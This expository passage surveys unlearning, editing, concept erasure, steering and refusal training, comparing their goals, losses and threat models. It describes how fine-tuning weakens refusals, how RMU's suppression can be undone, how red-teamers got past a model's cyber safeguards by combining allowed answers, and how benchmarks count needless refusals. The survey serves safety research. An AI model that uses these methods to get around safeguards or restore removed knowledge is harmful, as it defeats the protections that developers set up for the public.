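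GUARD-IT, the method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026), solves this problem with a gate. A small separate language model sorts the forget set into groups of similar texts, and the developer computes the main model's average activations for each group. The small model then compares each user's question with the groups. If none is similar enough, the main model answers as usual. Otherwise, GUARD-IT averages the activation vectors of the matching groups, removes whatever they share with the retain set, and subtracts part of the result from the model's activations. Finally, it rescales the activations to their original length. For example, subtracting (1, 0) from activations of (3, 4) gives (2, 4), which GUARD-IT rescales to about (2.2, 4.5) to restore the original length of 5.

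Turani and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. A Llama model with one billion weights passed easily when it had to forget two of the 200 authors. Its p-value was 0.77, and anything above 0.05 means the test did not detect a difference from the retrained reference. With ten authors to forget, the p-value was 0.0014, so the model failed. The two-author result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because a smaller forget set has fewer questions, which makes a difference harder to detect. The gate was essential, since this model's score on everything it was supposed to keep fell to zero when the researchers steered every input with a single vector.

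They also kept the gate but replaced the steering with an instruction to refuse. This version failed even with two authors (p = 0.003), because TOFU measures the probability the model assigns to the true answer, and an instruction to refuse doesn't change that probability much. Turani and colleagues take this to be the difference between a guardrail and effective unlearning.

The line is real, but it concerns only the model's output probabilities. The weights are still those trained on the forgotten authors, and anyone who has them can run the model without the steering. Turani and colleagues acknowledge that the content stays in the parameters, and intend the method for models whose weights users can't obtain. They also count it as an advantage that a developer can roll back a request, which would be impossible if the information were gone. GUARD-IT is therefore a form of suppression, although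 its answers can come close to those of the retrained reference model.

### Does scrambling remove the knowledge?

RMU does change the weights, so it is more plausible that it removes knowledge. To test this, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to pick the right WMDP answers from the activations of models treated with RMU. At every layer, the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, and the researchers concluded that RMU did more than hide the information.

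This test can't separate the two possibilities. RMU is designed to make hazardous questions produce nearly the same activations at the chosen layer. If it succeeds, the layers above receive almost no information that distinguishes one question from another, so a classifier there would fail even if the weights of those layers still held all the answers. A classifier in the layers below could also fail, because the model may not have retrieved the answer yet.

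Those later weights stay the same because RMU adjusts only the chosen layer and the two before it, which in Zephyr means three of 32 layers. Li and colleagues noted this and wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Further training on the forget set also restored the cybersecurity knowledge.

According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), RMU makes a model react strongly to particular keywords. Once the model detects a hazardous concept, its activations are distorted for every later token in the prompt. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, describes the distortion as junk that drowns out the useful signal. After this junk was cancelled in Zephyr, the model wrote coherently about hazardous topics again. It also regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP's biology questions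 and 45% on the cybersecurity questions.

Most of the apparent loss in biology was therefore suppression. The rest may be real removal. The note suggests that neurons which used to contribute knowledge now produce junk, so cancelling the junk doesn't restore what they did before. But preliminary experiments on this were inconclusive, and the cancellation may have been imperfect. Dang and colleagues also concede that their 2026 variants may only mask the knowledge.

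In a reply to the research note, one WMDP researcher was no longer sure whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal, and thought "circuit breaking" might describe it better.

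## Refusal training: teaching a model to decline

Developers who train a model to refuse don't have to claim that it has lost any knowledge. They choose a class of requests $H$ that the model should decline, such as requests for help with making a weapon, and aim for

$$\Pr[\text{the model declines } x] \approx \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \in H \\ 0 & \text{if } x \notin H \end{cases}$$

Refusal training aims to make a model decline, and this goal sets no condition on the model's weights, its activations or what it could have answered. Developers often want the model to keep the knowledge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but shouldn't repeat it as true in half of its answers on the subject.

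In the crop-pest example, the developer would have to choose which questions the model should decline, rather than choosing documents. These could be all questions about the pest, or only those about how to get rid of it. Either way, the vinegar method would stay in the model's weights.

### Examples and preferences

The simplest form of refusal training is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse, and found that it still gave unsafe replies to 6.2% of the harmful requests in their test. Further training on 256 safety examples reduced this to zero, as did training on about 10,000 harmful requests with refusals written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

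Developers also train on comparisons, which are often easier to collect than expertly written answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The chat model then learns by trial and error to write answers that score highly, with a penalty if they become too different from those it gave before this training. Another AI model can supply some of the ratings, using a rubric that people wrote to judge how harmless each answer is.

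There is a formula for the best possible result of this training. Let $r(x, y)$ be the reward for giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{ref}$ be the model before preference training (not the retrained reference). The ideal model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model initially refuses a certain request 40% of the time and gives a harmful reply 60% of the time. If $\beta$ is 1, the refusal earns a reward of 0 and the harmful reply earns −5, the ideal model refuses 99% of the time and gives the harmful reply 1% of the time. A lower reward would make the harmful reply rarer still, but no finite reward would bring its probability to zero. Even when it works perfectly, then, this kind of training only changes how likely the model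 is to give each of the answers it could already give.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to train on comparisons without a reward model or trial and error. Rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Rafailov and colleagues assume that a rater prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this assumption, by minimising

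$$L_{DPO} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\rho_l}{\rho_w}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the preferred answer's probability in the model being trained, divided by its probability in $\pi_{ref}$, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the other answer. The average is over all the rated pairs. In refusal training, $y_w$ might be a refusal and $y_l$ a harmful reply. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. The loss measures only how the two answers' probabilities have changed relative to each other, so it can fall even when the refusal becomes less likely. With $\beta$ set to 1, it falls to 0.22 if the refusal becomes twice as likely and the harmful reply half as likely, and to 0.18 if the refusal becomes half as likely and the harmful reply a tenth as likely.

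Each training step makes $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely. A weighting factor makes the step larger the more wrongly the model currently ranks the pair. In the example, this factor starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.2 once the refusal's probability has doubled and the harmful reply's has halved. Without it, training could cause the model's output to degenerate, much as gradient ascent does in unlearning. Negative preference optimization, the unlearning method, uses the same loss without the preferred answer, up to a constant multiplier.

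DPO did at least as well as the older methods in the original experiments, which used models with up to six billion weights. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

### Counting refusals

Researchers usually measure refusal by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests to which a model gives an unsafe reply. They use this name even when nobody is trying to get around the refusals, as in the tests on Llama. Another AI model typically judges the replies. HarmBench and StrongREJECT provide standard sets of harmful requests and standard ways of grading the replies. StrongREJECT also scores how specific and convincing a reply is, because a model can agree to help and then write something useless.

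A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so XSTest consists largely of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and counts how many the model refuses. OR-Bench, a newer test, has one set of harmful requests and another of harmless ones that sound alarming. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) combines seven tests into an average refusal rate and reports refusals of OR-Bench's harmless requests separately. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues warn that the average alone can't distinguish proper refusals from indiscriminate ones.

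AI companies also run their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The company tested each model on its own and then on Claude.ai, where a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) tells the model how to behave. Higher is better in the first two columns of results, and lower is better in the last two:

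| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests: model alone | Safe replies to harmful requests: Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused: model alone | Harmless requests refused: Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

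The instructions cut Fable 5.1's unsafe replies from 5.3% to 0.5% without changing its weights, but they also caused a few needless refusals. The grading was strict. Many of the failed replies, for example, discouraged drug use but included practical detail.

Anthropic also had a simulated user try to steer the model towards harm over a whole conversation. Reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set.

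### Why refusals are shallow

Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few words of its answer. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so it will probably refuse after opening with an apology and help after opening with agreement. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. A related idea is that safety training occupies a small, separable part of the weights, but Seth and colleagues describe this as contested.

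Fine-tuning a model on only harmless examples can also weaken its refusals. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, it raised the success rate of attacks on Llama from 6.2% to 75.4%. A developer who only wanted a better medical or legal assistant could weaken refusals by accident.

Guo and colleagues propose that the model still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning disrupts the last step, which turns recognition into a refusal. An older explanation is that a few unusual examples push the weights in the opposite direction from refusal training. But when Guo and colleagues chose examples that avoided this conflict, the rate still rose above 50%.

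To test this, they measured at each layer whether the activations at the start of a reply favoured words of refusal or compliance. In a version of Llama with extra refusal training, the refusal signal overtook the compliance signal in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger.

The researchers then made every reply begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". In the version of Llama trained on 10,000 refusals, this reduced the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 59.6% to 2.1%. In the version trained on 256 examples, the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. Some of this recovery may be ordinary text prediction, since apologies usually lead to refusals whether or not the model recognises any harm. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate back to zero, which more strongly suggests that the model still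 had most of what it needed to refuse.

In a third result, copying the last layer's activations from the refusing model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the refusal signal's lead. This is less informative than it looks, because the model only has to convert those activations into a word, so copying them is almost the same as copying the answer.

Llama's score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, also fell, from 68.6% to 55.0%. The damage was more specific to refusals in Qwen2.5 7B, whose attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6% while its MMLU score fell by less than five points. Both models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

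### One model with two levels of access

*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 9 November, describes two products that use the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

This arrangement has the same goal as refusal training, but most of the difference between the products lies outside the model. According to the system card for version 5.1, Fable and Mythos had identical weights and differed only in the safeguards around them. Any refusals Anthropic had trained into the weights were therefore the same in both.

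Refusal training also leaves the capability in the model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. For some capability tests, the company uses a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which implies that it doesn't think safeguards remove the capability.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the outer layer worked in an earlier version. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, checked requests and replies for dangerous biology. When one detected a problem, the request went to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Fable 5 itself did not have to recognise the danger or decline.

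Such safeguards can withstand long attempts to bypass them. One outside firm spent about 74 hours trying to get working cyberattacks from Fable 5.1 and never got one from that model alone. In four sessions, however, its testers succeeded by combining answers that Anthropic's policy allowed with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as much without Fable 5.1. Still, the sessions show a limit of judging requests one at a time, since a series of acceptable answers can add up to something the developer wanted to prevent.

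### Who enforces the refusal?

Refusal has an advantage over removal when knowledge has both good and bad uses. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, and making live vaccines requires growing the pathogens they protect against. If Anthropic removed this knowledge from a model's weights, drug researchers would lose it along with attackers. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so the company can use access controls to answer a verified researcher and turn away an anonymous user who asks the same question.

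The developer can also correct a refusal that turns out to be too broad. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that when Fable 5 was new, in June 2026, a journalist who asked "What is protein?" was sent to a weaker model. The question soon worked normally. In August, without retraining Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Adjustments can also make refusals broader. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, a new cybersecurity classifier flagged more harmless programming requests than before.

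This flexibility makes the system harder to evaluate. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that testing without the classifiers measures a model the public can't use, and that scores from tests with them may be out of date as soon as Anthropic changes a setting.

Refusal is also easy to add. A few hundred examples can noticeably change how a small model behaves, and a new system prompt requires no training. But because changing a model's behavior can take so little training, refusal is also easier to undo for anyone who has the weights.

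Anthropic can enforce its rules because Fable and Mythos run on computers it controls. When the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, Anthropic disabled both for all its customers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off access this way, because people can download the weights and run them without the classifiers, the system prompt or identity checks. The only safeguard that comes with the weights is the refusal training, which ordinary fine-tuning can weaken.

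For open-weight models, this is a strong argument for removing the capability instead, provided that the removal lasts. Methods described as unlearning may not achieve this. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* that many of them leave the dangerous knowledge intact and use previously inactive weights to suppress it, so they too fail under further training.

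## Are these one problem or several?

Anyone who looked only at the methods could easily conclude that the five communities are working on one problem. The argument has three premises:

1. Each method starts from examples of something unwanted, changes how the model responds to them and tries to preserve everything else.
2. The same losses turn up in different communities under different names.
3. Methods that share a task and a loss also share a goal.

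The first premise is roughly true and the second is well supported, but the third is false. If all three were true, a developer could rank an edit, an unlearning method and a round of refusal training on a single scale.

### What the methods share

Luo and colleagues make the argument most explicitly, though only for editing and unlearning. In slightly simplified notation, they describe both as minimising

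$$L = L_{change}(Q^{+}, q) + \lambda_1 L_{keep}(Q^{-}) + \lambda_2 R$$

Here $Q^{+}$ is the set of questions whose answers should change, and $q$ gives the probabilities the model should assign to the possible answers. $Q^{-}$ is the set of questions whose answers should stay the same, and $R$ penalises large changes to the weights. To edit the model's answer about what the crop pest eats, a developer could choose a $q$ that puts all the probability on "wheat". To make the model unlearn the answer, the developer would choose a $q$ that favours no answer. Luo and colleagues conclude that editing and unlearning differ only in $q$, which allows a fair comparison between them. Xu and colleagues give almost the same formula for most optimisation-based unlearning methods.

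The formula extends easily to refusal training, where $q$ would favour "I can't help with that". The losses overlap too. For example, *CALIBURN* (2026) notes that negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method, uses a loss adapted from chatbot training. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (Zeng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that makes a model forget private details about invented people. Its first step is to fine-tune the model on replies such as "I don't know", which is effectively refusal training. RMU began as an unlearning method and circuit breakers as a defence against harmful output, but their losses are also closely related.

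Researchers' descriptions of their own fields make the boundaries even less clear. Zeng and colleagues call unlearning a specialised branch of knowledge editing, Li and colleagues treat it as an edit whose new answer is "I don't know", and Qiu and colleagues call it "negative alignment".

### Where the examples come from

Some methods don't fit the first premise. SISA retrains part of a model without the unwanted documents, so it never adjusts the model's response to them. PISCES starts from internal features that a person has checked. Activation steering doesn't change the stored weights, and *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) separates it from unlearning and editing for this reason. These exceptions are fairly minor because a broader formula could probably include most of them.

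A more serious difficulty is that requests rarely come with examples. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to stop a model from reciting particular songs and books. The words of a song can be scattered across a training collection. Passages matching "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in at least 147 documents in one collection, and its lyrics also appeared elsewhere on the web in a Python file and a sandwich review. About a fifth of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matched seven-word sequences in a collection older than the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

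The researchers picked 50 works that each model could partly recite, used a standard word-matching search to collect a forget set, and applied a variant of NPO. They counted a passage as recitable if the model, given 100 characters, had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of continuing with exactly the next 100. On average across the six models, the number of recitable passages fell by 21.4% in the requested works and by 23.4% in works that nobody had asked to remove. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 28.9% and 51.2%. When the researchers instead built the forget set from the test passages, the models almost completely stopped reciting the requested works but also lost other texts and, in some cases, general abilities.

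An unlearning method's score therefore depends partly on who chose the examples in the forget set. Two communities given the same request could choose different forget sets and get different results, even with the same loss.

They could also disagree about what "everything else" includes. Jha and colleagues want a model that can no longer recite *Harry Potter* to keep its knowledge of the story. One of their test questions is where the Dursleys make Harry sleep, and the model should still answer "cupboard under the stairs". Researchers erasing Harry Potter as a concept would count that answer as a failure.

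### One loss, several goals

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the pest model to answer "I don't know" to every question about the pest. This may fully succeed as refusal training, but it fails as data deletion, because a model retrained without the 10 named documents would still say that the pest eats barley. The loss and the final weights are the same whichever goal the developer had, so we can't tell from either whether the developer has succeeded.

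The formula from Luo and colleagues can cover so many goals because it doesn't specify which questions belong in $Q^{+}$ or what $q$ should be, and the communities disagree about both. For data deletion, $q$ would have to be the retrained reference model's answer. For the question about the pest's diet, that is "barley", the same answer the model already gives, so the neutral $q$ that Luo and colleagues assign to unlearning would be wrong.

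Their experiment also made the two tasks more alike than usual, because the unlearning method taught the model replacement facts. Comparing methods makes sense when they have the same target. Li and colleagues could compare editing with unlearning because they judged both by whether the model stopped giving the correct answers to the same questions. They would have needed a different test to find out which method came closer to a retrained model.

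### Removing examples or removing a pattern

Two papers from 2026 argue that even the word "unlearning" covers more than one problem. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish training, which fits a model to particular examples, from learning, which means doing well on new examples of the same kind. They would therefore use "untraining" for removing the influence of the examples in the forget set, and "unlearning" for removing the whole pattern that those examples represent.

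Untraining is data deletion under another name. For unlearning, Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a second definition. Let $F$ be the forget set and $F_{full}$ the set of all training examples that show the unwanted concept or behaviour, so that $F$ may contain only some of them. As before, $D$ is the training set, $A$ is the training procedure and $U$ is the method. Unlearning requires

$$U(A(D), F, D) \approx A(D \setminus F_{full})$$

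where ≈ means that the two sides have indistinguishable probability distributions. Untraining has $A(D \setminus F)$ on the right instead. If the forget set already contains every relevant example, the two definitions are the same.

In the crop-pest example, $F$ contains 10 documents and $F_{full}$ contains 50. Suppose the 10 documents say only that the pest eats barley, and the other 40 say so too. An untraining request for these 10 then requires no change to the model. An unlearning request for the same 10 could require a large change, because a model trained without any of the 50 could only guess what the pest eats. For illustration, unlearning might have to lower the model's accuracy on that question from a hypothetical 95% to 5%.

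Untraining can also have larger effects. For example, it should remove the vinegar method. If the document about vinegar helped the model with other texts, untraining should make the model worse at those too, because a model retrained without the document would have the same weakness.

There is some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on removing the effects of corrupted training data. Methods designed for a complete list of the corrupted examples failed badly when the researchers had found only some of them. Confusing untraining with unlearning can also make test results misleading. Membership inference might find no trace of the 10 documents while the model retains its knowledge of the pest, which would count as successful untraining but failed unlearning.

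As Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge, the second definition doesn't determine which pattern to remove when the forget set is incomplete. Ten documents about the pest are also about crop pests and about farming, so someone still has to decide what $F_{full}$ includes.

The paper considers two objections. The first is that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues reply that nobody has defined these terms, and that it is unclear whether they describe a method's input or its result. A method given 10 documents might change nothing, remove only those documents' influence or remove the whole concept, and all three could be called "data unlearning". The second objection is that new terms are unnecessary if each paper states its problem clearly. Triantafillou and colleagues reply that a shared vocabulary would make it easier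 to apply one paper's findings to another. This reply is less convincing, because clear statements would already prevent most of the confusion the paper describes.

### Keeping the word for data deletion

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No want to restrict the term instead. They would use "machine unlearning" only for data deletion, and they sort the other work into five groups:

- **Suppression** makes certain outputs less likely, as gradient ascent and NPO do.
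- **Obfuscation** scrambles activations, as RMU and circuit breakers do.
- **Editing** replaces what the model asserts.
- **Refusal** trains the model to decline.
- **Inference-time intervention** uses filters, instructions or other controls without changing the weights.

Ren and colleagues sort the methods differently. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as removal because that is what the methods' designers intended, though they doubt that the methods achieve it.

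The main argument for the restriction is that researchers can determine from a dataset what data deletion requires, but not what the other requests require. "Forget Stephen King" could refer to his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussions of the film versions, so someone has to choose which of these the request covers. Yoon, Jun and No also warn that tests built for one goal reward the wrong thing when used for another.

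They imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's AI, and later has to make the model unlearn them. A model that refused to answer those problems would pass a simple test while keeping the general skill it gained from the solutions. Data deletion requires the model to lose as much of that skill as a model retrained without the solutions would lack. A method that deliberately preserves the skill may be useful, but it isn't machine unlearning in their sense.

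Yoon, Jun and No take five objections seriously. Two of them defend the broader use of the word, on the grounds that suppressing harmful answers meets a real need, often without access to the training data, and that many products only need the model not to reveal something. They accept both points. But withholding an answer isn't enough when the request is to remove the data's influence, or when the effect has to survive later changes to the model.

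Two further objections concern the retrained reference. The first is that retraining a very large model is usually impractical. Yoon, Jun and No reply that a goal can be well defined even if it is hard to reach. Researchers can use a stand-in, such as a version of the model saved before the data entered training, or make a more modest claim. The second objection is that a retrained model might be the wrong goal, since it could invent an answer about the deleted material or learn the right one from other documents. Yoon, Jun and No accept both possibilities. Someone who wants the model to stay silent in those cases is asking for something other than data deletion.

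The critics' last objection is that researchers could keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers. Their opponents call this a reasonable compromise if each qualifier comes with a definite guarantee and a standard of comparison. With that concession, the two sides disagree on little of substance.

The two papers use "unlearned" for opposite results. For Triantafillou and colleagues, a model has unlearned the pest from 10 documents when it knows no more about the pest than if all 50 had been missing. For Yoon, Jun and No, a model has unlearned when it matches one trained on the other 990 documents and still knows about barley.

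Yet the papers agree that these are different problems, and their arguments fit together fairly well. Deciding whether "the pest" includes related insects is a policy choice, as Yoon, Jun and No insist. Once someone makes that choice, $F_{full}$ is fixed, and the definition from Triantafillou and colleagues gives a standard to compare against.

### What the law wants removed

The people who request removals don't share one goal either. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Bogen and colleagues, a group that includes both computer scientists and lawyers, describe five mismatches between legal or policy aims and technical methods:

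1. Suppressing an output does not delete training data.
2. Deleting training data does not reliably prevent similar outputs.
3. A model is not the same thing as its outputs.
4. An output is not the same thing as what people do with it.
5. Any of these methods may damage something that nobody meant to touch.

In privacy cases, the right method depends on the complaint. If Susan objects that a company trained on her data without her consent, deleting the data may be enough, and suppressing the model's output may not address her complaint. Deletion may not be enough if she is worried about people discovering a health condition, because a user could tell the model her age and address, and it might infer the condition from what it learned about similar people. Suppression is sometimes enough legally. In 2019, the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results in EU countries,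 but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

Copyright law creates a different difficulty. The image model CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, so it resembles a model retrained without Disney's pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the licensed images include people's own photographs of the character. Preventing this might require removing other cartoon mice too. No unlearning method can separate infringing images from legal ones, since courts have no formula for deciding when two works are too similar, and a parody that looks much like the original may be legal.

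Removal for safety is difficult because harmless knowledge can combine into something dangerous. High-school chemistry is enough to work out the formulas of some toxic molecules, but few people would want a model without that knowledge. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test a method against a particular legal requirement, and judges and regulators to decide what counts as a reasonable effort in each area. They suspect that people often care mainly about what the model outputs.

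### The crop pest under each goal

In the running example, the request names 10 of the 50 documents about the pest. Most of the other 40 mention that it eats barley, but only one of the 10 mentions that farmers get rid of it with vinegar. The edit in the table replaces "barley" with "wheat".

| Goal | What changes | Done when | Says "barley"? | Says "vinegar"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data deletion ("untraining") | The influence of the 10 documents | The model matches one trained on the other 990 | Yes | Only by guessing |
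| Removing the pattern (the broader "unlearning") | The influence of all 50 documents | The model matches one trained on the other 950 | Only by guessing | Only by guessing |
| Model editing | The answer about the pest's diet | The model says "wheat" however someone words the question, and other answers stay the same | No | Yes |
| Concept erasure: unreadable | The activations in a layer | No classifier of a chosen kind can tell from them whether a text is about the pest | Possibly | Possibly |
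| Concept erasure: no generation | What the model can write about the pest | It can't give correct information about the pest, and other subjects are intact | No | No |
| Representation engineering | The activations that accompany the pest | The model no longer gives the facts, and its activations for other texts are normal | Not during the intervention | Not during the intervention |
| Refusal training | How likely the model is to decline | It declines questions about the pest and answers all others | No, it declines | No, it declines |

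No single model could satisfy every row. Data deletion requires the model to keep "barley", editing requires it to give "wheat", and refusal training requires it to give neither. Because these requirements conflict, even perfect methods couldn't merge them into one goal.

Some of the goals nearly coincide in special cases. If the request named all 50 documents, deleting the data and removing the pattern would be the same goal, and the resulting model would also nearly meet the standard for preventing generation, failing only when it guessed correctly. It still wouldn't count as a success for refusal training, because a model trained on nothing about the pest might make up an answer instead of declining.

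A user can also put the removed information back in a prompt. Suppose someone pastes in the vinegar document and asks how to get rid of the pest. After perfect data deletion, the model should answer "vinegar", because the retrained reference could also use the document. But a model trained to refuse questions about the pest should still refuse.

### Skills with no documents to delete

Both definitions of unlearning need a set of training examples to leave out, and some capabilities may have no such set. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore exclude general skills, such as detecting edges in images, from their definition. Finding mistakes in computer code is probably a similar skill for language models. To leave out every document that helped with it, a developer might have to remove most of the code and a lot of writing about logic. The retrained model would lack much more than the unwanted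 skill, so it would be a poor standard for removing that skill alone.

Removing dangerous knowledge is an intermediate case. Triantafillou and colleagues count this as unlearning, but note that researchers working on large language models often don't know which training examples produced a behaviour. The forget set may not even have been part of the training data. They suggest broadening the definition to allow for this, but a broader definition would still need a way to identify $F_{full}$.

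The unauthorised mathematical solutions present the reverse problem, because the developer knows exactly which examples to leave out but not how much of the model's mathematical skill came from them. In principle, the developer could find out by retraining the model without them. This isn't possible for a skill with no identifiable examples, so the developer has to specify what the model should no longer be able to do and then test whether anyone can still get it to do that.

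## Threat models and side effects: what each community leaves untested

A developer who has made the pest model stop mentioning vinegar might test it by asking about the pest in ten different ways. This test is reasonable if people can only use the model through the developer's website, but poor if anyone can download it. A threat model is a statement of who might try to recover the removed knowledge, with what access and what resources. The five communities assume different attackers, often without saying so, and look for different kinds of damage to the rest of the model.

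### Levels of access

The weakest attacker can only send prompts, which may be plain rewordings of a question, text written to get past a refusal, or strings found by automated search. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) considered an especially mild case, a user asking simple questions in various formats, and found that unlearning methods performed poorly even then. This failure also matters for attackers with more access, because they can send the same prompts.

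Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The customer supplies examples, and the company trains and runs a copy on its own computers. An attacker could use this to restore what was removed from the model. Li and colleagues, who created the WMDP test, suggested that the company could apply unlearning after the fine-tuning, before anyone uses the model.

Nobody can step in like this once an attacker has the weights. The attacker can read the activations, train the model further, and run it without filters or steering. Threat models that grant weight access differ in what else the attacker has. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) assumes an attacker who has the unlearned model and a small part of the forget set, but not the original model. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026), the attacker has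 the weights from before and after an edit and tries to work out which facts the developer changed.

An auditor or a data subject (the person whose data a company holds) wants proof that the data is gone from the model. In Susan's case, the data is her phone number. Barez and colleagues note that the law treats deletion as something that either happened or didn't, while existing checks give only probabilities. If an auditor fails to extract the number, a better attack might still succeed. Because the formal definitions of deletion concern the whole procedure, the auditor would also need records of how the developer trained the model.

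How much attacker access a method must withstand depends on the harm. In the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) consider it enough for a model to stop reproducing copyrighted text under ordinary conditions. For hazardous knowledge, they want the model to be equivalent to one that never trained on it, and they found no method that reliably achieves this.

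### What the usual tests leave out

| Community | Assumed adversary | Standard of success | Measure of side effects | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | Usually someone who can only ask questions | The model matches the retrained reference, or stops giving the forgotten answers | Accuracy on the retain set, general exam scores | Further training by an attacker; harmless uses of the same concept |
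| Model editing | Usually nobody; in some newer work, a malicious editor | The model gives the new answer, however someone words the question | Specificity | Extraction of the old answer; facts that follow from the edit |
| Concept erasure | Someone who trains a linear classifier on the activations, or prompts for the concept | The classifier does no better than a constant guess, or the model can't produce the concept | Accuracy on the intended task, quality on similar subjects | Non-linear classifiers, new data, what the attacker already knows |
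| Representation engineering | Someone who writes prompts, occasionally someone who alters activations | The behaviour changes, or harmful replies stop | Fluency, exam scores, sometimes other behaviours | An attacker who changes the weights or runs the model without the intervention |
| Refusal training | Someone who writes prompts to get past refusals | The model declines harmful requests | Needless refusals, exam scores | What the model still knows |

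These are tendencies, with exceptions in each community. According to Shankar and colleagues, most published tests of unlearning assume an attacker who can only ask the model questions. They conclude that the main benchmarks (TOFU, RWKU, WMDP and MUSE) detect suppression well but can't certify removal against someone who tries to bring the knowledge back. For example, the unlearning method in *BLADE* (2026) held up against four kinds of attack that didn't change the weights, but it did worse when an attacker could fine-tune the model on the original forget set. The details of the fine-tuning test are in an appendix.

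Editing researchers have had less reason to consider attackers, since they usually aim to correct a fact rather than hide one. Their three standard measures don't include extraction. Patil and colleagues were an early exception, and Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) are another. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, they found that switching off the same small share of the edited weights for every fact usually restored the original answer.

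Some newer work on editing treats the editor as the attacker, for example someone who writes a falsehood into an open-weight model and republishes it. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) aims to undo such edits and restore the original answers. Unlike in deletion, it helps here if the old knowledge survives the edit.

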